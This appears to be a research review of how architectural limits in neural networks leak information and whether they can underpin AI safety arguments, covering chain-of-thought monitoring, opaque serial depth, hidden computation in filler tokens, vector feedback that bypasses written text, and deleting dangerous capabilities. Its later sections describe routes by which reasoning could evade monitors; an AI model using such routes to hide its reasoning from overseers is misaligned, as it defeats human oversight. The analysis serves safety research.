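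*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a component that breaks this guarantee while leaving the mask intact. A mixture of experts normally sends each token to the few blocks, or experts, that suit it best. Expert-choice routing instead lets each expert take the tokens that score highest for it, so a later token can displace an earlier one. The earlier token's treatment then reveals something about the text that follows. Each layer can leak more than

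K · log₂((1 − R) / R) bits per token

where K is the average number of experts per token and R is that number divided by the total. With 2 of 16 experts, R is 1/8 and the formula gives about 5.6 bits. Nine layers can leak about 50 bits, and 17 are enough to pick out one token from a vocabulary of 131,072. In a training run with this routing, the loss dropped abnormally, by about 10 percent. Such an improvement is useless when the model writes new text, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

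### What later layers can recover

The data processing inequality is a general theorem about lost information. If Z is computed from X alone, then for any quantity Y,

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information. Processing X can't add information about Y that X didn't contain. For example, once instance normalization has given a weak map and a strong one the same values, no later layer, however large, can work out from those values which map it was.

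StyleGAN's droplets are consistent with this theorem because the spike enters the map before normalization. The inequality limits what later layers can recover, but earlier layers can still store information in a form that survives normalization. The theorem also requires that everything in Z comes through X. In a pre-norm transformer, the residual stream bypasses every normalization layer, so information that a normalization layer erases may still reach later blocks.

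Information can also be present but hard to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) measures only what a reader with limited computing power can extract, and by this measure computation can "create usable information", for instance by decrypting a message. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any. A simple readout that finds nothing at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the path is closed, since later layers may be able to decode more than the readout can.

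The number of bits a layer can hold is a firmer limit. Ten yes-or-no units can carry at most ten bits, whatever training does. A real number has no such limit, since it can hold two others by alternating their digits, as 0.3572 holds 0.37 and 0.52. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that in a deterministic network with continuous inputs and common activation functions, the mutual information between the input and any hidden layer is infinite. Computers store numbers with limited precision, but even a layer of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. Making a layer narrow therefore excludes little information unless the designer also makes its values coarse or noisy. A designer who adds noise must also limit the size of the values, because training can otherwise overcome the noise by making the signal stronger.

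### Limits that assume how a path will be used

The concept units in concept bottleneck models can carry extra information, though the designers of these models assumed they would carry only the named concepts. Almudévar and colleagues measured this extra information on five image datasets. They left some relevant facts about each image off the concept list and trained a classifier to recover them from the concept units. In the table, leakage is the share of the uncertainty about these facts that the units removed, beyond what the true concept labels already explained. The last column gives results for a model trained with their strongest penalty on extra information.

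| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary concept model | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (rendered objects) | Leakage | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| | Task accuracy | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered objects) | Leakage | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| | Task accuracy | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Leakage | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| | Task accuracy | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | Leakage | 3.8% | 2.4% |
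| | Task accuracy | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | Leakage | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| | Task accuracy | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The task on the rendered images was to name an object's shape, which the listed concepts barely help with. Models that passed on only yes-or-no concepts scored 24.2 percent on MPI3D and 29.7 percent on Shapes3D, so most of the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy must have come from extra information in the exact values of its units. The penalty removed the measured leakage on these simple images but hardly reduced it on CIFAR-10. A limit enforced through the loss is therefore much less dependable than one enforced by leaving a path out of the network.

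The ordinary models also retained facts irrelevant to the task, with leakage of 7.4 percent on MPI3D and 20.6 percent on Shapes3D. Nothing in training removed these facts. The second and third conditions therefore apply to whether a network *uses* excluded information. The information can still be present whenever a path exists, which matters if the designer promised that it would be absent.

Other available workarounds go unused because they offer no benefit. For example, Ran-Milo's models with ReLU attention could have formed sinks but didn't, because they could do the task without them.

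### Paths that training doesn't find

Gradient descent can fail to find a solution even when one exists and would lower the loss. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. It got less than 1 percent right after ordinary training on questions and answers. The same architecture reached 100 percent when training began with the intermediate steps written out and gradually removed them, so parameters that solve the problem exist.

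With ordinary training, the small model quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third, but never the four in between. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on ten products of single digits, including those that contribute through carrying. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had settled into a local optimum, where no small step lowers the loss. A model with 12 layers and 8 heads got stuck in the same way. The small model learned the task without written steps when they added a second loss for predicting a running sum.

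A different optimizer can also find a path that ordinary training misses. A stack of linear layers, which only multiply and add, is mathematically equivalent to one linear layer, so extra depth shouldn't help. But OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) exploited the fact that computers may round numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ to zero, which makes the network nonlinear at that scale. If m is the smallest number the computer keeps, 0.4m and 0.5m both become zero. Adding them and then dividing by m gives 0, while dividing first and then adding gives 0.9.

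The proof that a linear network can compute only linear functions assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round floating-point numbers, which makes the network slightly nonlinear. The usual gradient calculation ignores this rounding, and a linear network trained with it recognized 92 percent of handwritten digits in a test set. OpenAI then kept the activations tiny and used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and measure the loss directly. Accuracy rose to 96.7 percent.

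Models can also start to use a path as they improve. Researchers have tested whether language models can use filler, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, for hidden computation. The dots carry no meaning, but the model computes a new vector at each one, and later tokens can attend to it. An early test on commercial models found no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) then showed that small transformers can learn to use filler, but only after training on written reasoning whose steps can run in parallel. The paper distinguished what a transformer can express from what it can easily learn.

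Some large recent models benefit from filler without any such special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to 72 percent on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31 to 61 percent on systems of equations. To test whether the model used what it computed at the filler dots, they copied the keys and values stored there from one question into another. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates. Filler didn't help Qwen3 480B with addition, but testing only the early models would still have led to the wrong conclusion that large models make no use of filler.

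### What the known cases leave out

The published cases don't show how often limits fail, because researchers mostly found these failures through the problems they caused. StyleGAN's droplets were visible in its images. Attention sinks drew interest when they disrupted compression and long conversations, and Ran-Milo adds that they can mislead people who use attention to interpret a model. Researchers have no reason to look for a leak without visible effects, and they rarely write papers about limits that hold.

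These two biases have opposite effects, so the true rate could be higher or lower than it appears from the literature. If researchers had found 20 leaks among 200 limits without testing the other 180, the failure rate could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent. Some researchers deliberately looked for leaks, as in the noise-sequence experiments, but they chose designs where they already suspected one. This selection doesn't undermine the individual experiments, which show that particular leaks happen and often how they happen.

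Another objection is that gradient descent can produce a spike without the intention implied by Karras and colleagues, who suggested that the StyleGAN generator was "intentionally sneaking signal strength information past instance normalization". If a slightly larger spike lowers the loss, the next step enlarges it. In Tan and colleagues' account, the droplet doesn't even need to be useful, since noise starts it and normalization amplifies it.

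Describing training as an intelligent adversary leads people to expect it to look for a way around a barrier. When Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100, a way around the cap existed, but training diverged instead of finding it. The objection to this wording therefore counts against predictions that training will always find a substitute, but it doesn't affect measurements of whether excluded information changes a network's output.

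A limit can also still serve its purpose after a network finds a way around it, so calling it defeated is misleading. Normalization layers exist mainly to stabilize training, and they still do so in models with many outliers. StyleGAN users could still combine styles from different faces despite the droplets. Softmax attention still lets a model select relevant tokens even when many heads put most of their attention on a sink token.

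This objection removes some of the most famous examples from the list of failures, leaving those in which excluding information was the purpose or an explicit assumption. Concept scores were supposed to contain only their concepts, and CycleGAN's reconstruction loss relied on the assumption that a map would store a photograph's content as roads and buildings. Expert-choice routing breaks a rule that every ordinary language model depends on. The removed examples still show how information gets through, since a designer who relied on normalization to hide a signal's strength could have the same problem as StyleGAN.

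### How to measure the failure rate

A study of the failure rate would have to choose which limits to test before anyone knew which ones fail. It could draw 50 papers at random from all those at one year's major conferences that introduce a layer or module meant to exclude something. For each paper, the researchers would record in advance what the designers meant to exclude, in the designers' own words, so that they wouldn't count a stabilizing layer as a failed barrier.

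They would then run two tests on each design. The first would train a copy of the network to output the excluded quantity, as Pfrommer and colleagues did with position. Success would prove that a path exists and that training can find it. If training failed, the path might be absent or just hard to find, so the researchers would also try other optimizers and look for a proof that no path exists.

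For the second test, the researchers would take a network trained for its normal task and change only the excluded quantity, first with the suspected route open and then with it blocked. They would need a wide range of inputs. Ran-Milo describes a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but puts its attention on the first token in ordinary prose, so a test on code alone would miss this attention sink. They should also report the size of each effect, not only whether it is statistically detectable.

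The difference between the two results would be the share of limits that training can get past but normally doesn't. Those limits would need retesting in larger models, given what happened with filler tokens. A sample of 50 would give only a rough answer. Ten failures would put the rate between about 11 and 33 percent, and with no failures it could still be as high as 6 percent.

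## Safety arguments that rest on architecture

An architectural limit can hold for every possible setting of the parameters and still be a poor basis for a safety argument. The argument also has to connect the limit to the property that would make the model safe. Researchers have tried to do this for models with very few connections, models that do their long reasoning in text, and models that keep a dangerous capability in parameters a developer can delete.

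### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Two neurons with a weight of zero between them have no direct connection, so a network whose weights are mostly zero should be easier to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. In a 2,048×2,048 matrix, that leaves about 4,200 weights, or roughly two per neuron.

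The procedure guarantees few connections, but the researchers want a model whose computations a person can understand. To measure progress, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything outside it frozen at its average value. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Freezing the circuit and leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance, so the model depended on it.

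The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, so the size of a single value represents the nesting depth. A second head compares this value with a threshold set by an attention sink. For example, a threshold of 0.15 would separate a nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens (an average of 0.2) from a flat list with one (an average of 0.1). But when the nested list reaches 20 tokens, its average also falls to 0.1, and the circuit treats it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted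 this kind of error from the circuit, then found it in the full model and in dense models of similar ability, which is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size.

However, limiting a network to few connections doesn't determine what each neuron means. Only some neurons in the string circuit had a single meaning across all the training data. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. The exact size of some values also carried information, as it does for the scores in concept bottleneck models.

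Gao and colleagues count one connection for each nonzero weight, so their circuits also leave out the links created by a normalization layer's shared denominator. This probably matters little on the 20 tasks, because the circuits worked with everything outside them frozen, and a frozen value can't send a signal through a denominator. The test doesn't cover other kinds of text.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had a workable explanation, a far larger fraction than in dense models. The paper also counted zeros as trivially interpretable, which would make the total high in any model that is mostly zeros, so the share among nonzero weights is more informative.

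Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models, and they haven't managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A second such edit had a weaker effect. A safety claim about the dense model would then depend on how closely the two models match, which training encourages but the architecture doesn't guarantee.

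### Long reasoning has to pass through text

Before answering a hard question, many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and developers monitor this text for signs of harmful behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the transformer architecture gives some reason to rely on this monitoring. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens but never back down, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text.

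The architecture limits how much serial computation can happen between tokens, while developers want people to be able to tell from the text what the model is doing. Korbak and colleagues connect the two by arguing that models learn from human writing and so, by default, use words much as people do. But even when computation passes through text, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that some relevant reasoning may never appear in the text, and that some serious harms may not require long reasoning.

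*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may lack the relevant information, a reader may be unable to understand it, or the reader may understand it and still draw the wrong conclusion. The architectural argument helps only with missing information, and only for tasks that need long reasoning. The paper also reports that models became easier to monitor when trained for it, so much of monitorability depends on training. It is still unclear how well these gains survive further training.

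### How much computation fits between tokens

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) turns the argument into a measurement. The paper breaks a network's computation into operations on one or two numbers and marks the points that people can read, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between readable points. Operations that run in parallel don't add to it, so adding 4,096 numbers takes only 12 steps, because the network can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

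For Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers calculated upper bounds on depth ranging from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The true depth could be lower, since a shorter chain might compute the same result. They also worked out how depth grows in other designs. Here L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of each token's vector.

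| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with readable text | L · (log T + log D) |
| Network with a recurrent state passed from token to token | (L + T) · log D |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors instead of text | L · T · (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory made of vectors | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

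depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the vector length adds only 240. Sheffield and colleagues, working at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, looked at open models with a chain of thought and found none with a depth above 17,000. If the 60-layer model instead reasoned for 10,000 steps by passing vectors to itself, its depth would be about 52 million.

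Sheffield and colleagues classify tokens by origin. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it from human-understandable material and nobody later added unreadable outputs or retrained the model to use its tokens as a code for another kind of data. They chose this definition so that a developer can calculate the depth of a design before training it. The measured depth stays the same even if ordinary training gradually makes the text incomprehensible, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the text.

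The result can depend heavily on which points count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) analysed a Google model that produces text by refining it over several steps. Its depth is at most 608,016 if people can't read what passes between the steps, and 23,571 if they can. The corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model has a bound of 21,235. The design is therefore either 28.6 times or 1.1 times as deep as the ordinary one, and circuit theory can't decide between them. (An automated calculator produced these bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that theirs gave results about 28 percent above careful hand calculations for Gemma 3.)

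Models may also use much less depth than they have. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can state a person's birth year directly when finding it requires first identifying a second person. All the models could answer the one-step version almost perfectly, but most were close to guessing on the two-step version. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. This is reassuring about models of that size, but the ability started to appear in the largest ones, so a study of smaller models would have missed it.

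*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method can compress the reasoning for a truly serial task into a few tokens or a few hidden steps. Filler tokens don't help with such tasks, because all the computation they add happens within one pass through the layers. The gains from filler that Brauer and colleagues measured in DeepSeek V3 are compatible with this if their questions mainly needed more parallel computation. The theorem supports the structural part of Korbak and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't cover harmful tasks that need little serial work. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, must cover those tasks too. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore requires separate evidence that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing anything down.

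### Designs that feed back more than text

The text-only limit also restricts what a model can do. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while the top-layer vector behind it can hold tens of thousands. The model uses that vector to choose a token and then discards it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, feed it back instead. The next input to the bottom layer is

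(W_H · h) ⊙ σ(W_G · e)

where h is the previous top-layer vector, e is the embedding of the token just written, W_H and W_G are learned matrices, and σ is the sigmoid function. The token now acts as a gate on a much larger signal.

Models with this feedback and 1 billion parameters matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra matrices added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for each token. The models also often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if they kept some intermediate results in the vector. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the idea by also letting each part of the network use the previous token's outputs from its own level and above.

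Wang and colleagues note that the feedback doesn't change how total serial depth grows as a model writes, because ordinary models already run all their layers once per token. This is consistent with the figure of 52 million because opaque depth, unlike total depth, excludes paths through written tokens. With feedback, a computation can continue across thousands of tokens without any of its intermediate results passing through the text.

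A milder change is to run the same layers several times before writing each token, which is known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer. Two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, so a looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one. In September 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. Several safety researchers were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues quote him as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

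OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't name architecture as the cause. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed significantly, but say the cause is unclear. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, even a strict limit on depth would not be enough to preserve the ability to monitor models.

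### Confining a capability to chosen parameters

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control where a network learns something. During training, the method multiplies gradients by masks, usually made of zeros and ones, that depend on the example. This lets a developer choose which parameters an example changes. For instance, a developer could restrict the updates from text about dangerous biology to a small group of parameters, then delete that group after training.

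Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. In a model with 64 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each block for the knowledge to be removed. Training then treated text in three ways:

- Text labelled as belonging to the unwanted topic changed only the reserved parameters.
- For text labelled as harmless, the network ran with the reserved parameters switched off, so it learned to work without them.
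- Unlabelled text trained the whole network as usual.

The earlier version masked the gradients of activations, which still let unwanted text update some of the other weights. Shilov and colleagues prevented this by masking the gradients of the weights instead.

The masks guarantee that correctly labelled text does not change the protected weights, and deletion erases what the reserved weights store. These steps do not ensure that the finished model lacks the capability, which is what developers want, because knowledge can still reach the protected weights through unlabelled text. For instance, a medical article with no biology label may explain how a virus enters a cell.

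To measure this leakage, the researchers trained the model on stories in English and Spanish and then removed Spanish. In one run, they left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Leakage is the second token count divided by the first, here about 0.7 percent. It stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. Filtering out the labelled text before training has a leakage of 100 percent by this definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

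The reserved parameters seem to absorb related knowledge. Once training on labelled examples has stored some Spanish in them, unlabelled Spanish text also updates mostly those parameters. Gradient measurements on the trained model support this explanation.

However, the leakage figures may be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises its loss even if it still knows a good deal of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparisons but not in the leakage measurement, because they wanted fewer settings to adjust across model sizes.

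Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but this is only an eightfold range. If a training set contained a billion unlabelled tokens about a dangerous topic, even 1 percent leakage would be equivalent to 10 million tokens. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that small absolute amounts of harmful data can influence large models.

In a more realistic test, the researchers removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At equal performance on other topics, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, as intended. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 to 6 percent.

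They then retrained each model on biology to see how quickly the knowledge returned. A model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training by a standard method needed only 50 steps to become as good at biology as one trained on everything. The model with deleted parameters needed 350, the same as one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. It may have taken longer partly because it was slightly weaker overall. In later steps, it relearned about as fast as a model with similar general performance whose training data had excluded only the biology articles.

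These experiments measured prediction loss, and the models were far too small to test directly for dangerous abilities. Shilov and colleagues also expect the method to remain vulnerable when a user supplies the missing knowledge in a prompt.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) instead describes a method meant to make later learning harder. Activation functions such as ReLU are flat for sufficiently negative inputs, so almost no gradient passes back through them. The method first trains a temporary copy of the model on related material to find the units that learning would activate, then pushes the inputs of those units into the flat region. Gradient descent must be able to reach a solution by small steps, and the method is designed to block those steps. It doesn't block every route, since later training might use other units.

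### What a structural guarantee is worth

The strongest reason to use architecture in a safety argument is that some of its guarantees hold for every input and every parameter setting. Behavioural tests cover only a sample of situations, and a model may behave differently in others. A causal mask blocks later tokens even in a model with harmful tendencies, and a depth limit still applies to that model. A developer can also calculate depth before paying for a training run, when the design is still cheap to change.

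The main objection is that these guarantees cover connections, paths and parameters, while safety depends on what the network uses them to represent and do. Arguments based on sparse weights, readable tokens or deleted parameters need separate evidence about meaning, as those based on SoLU layers do, because counting connections or operations can't provide it.

The guarantees are still useful despite that objection. If a proof shows that a model can't compute a certain plan between one token and the next, researchers have less to test and can focus monitoring on whether people understand the text. The proof's value depends on how confident researchers are that the dangerous task needs that much serial computation, and for most tasks nobody has a good estimate.

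A guarantee about a model also doesn't automatically cover the product built around it. A model may have a low opaque depth by itself, but the opaque path can become much longer if the developer adds a memory that stores activation vectors or connects several copies that exchange them.

### Tests before relying on a limit

After training, researchers should look for leakage in a way that suits the claim:

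- For a sparse model, they can check each circuit on ordinary text as well as the task used to find it, and vary the exact sizes of its values.
- For readable reasoning, they can measure what the model achieves without writing anything, then edit its written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.
- For a deleted capability, they can compare how quickly the model relearns it with how quickly a model that never saw the material learns it.

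They should also repeat the tests at several larger sizes, because the effect of size differs between proposals. Leakage into protected parameters fell with size in the small models tested, while reasoning without text improved. Even a consistent trend from 8 to 64 million parameters is weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger, so the developer should repeat the measurement on the model it intends to release.

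The third test is to compare models with and without the limit, using the same amount of computation. The difference shows roughly how much a network could gain by getting around the limit, or a developer by abandoning it. In existing tests, confining a capability carries a penalty of about 5 to 6 percent, which a developer might accept for a dangerous subject. The penalty for sparse weights is at least a hundredfold, so they are more realistic for research models than for products. Relaxing the text-only limit gave Wang and colleagues' models roughly the benefit of 50 percent more training data with almost no extra computation per token, and developers can make that change whether or not a network learns to get around the limit. A safety case that relies on the limit should therefore specify the maximum opaque depth it assumes, and the developer should recalculate that depth whenever the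 architecture, memory or links between models change.
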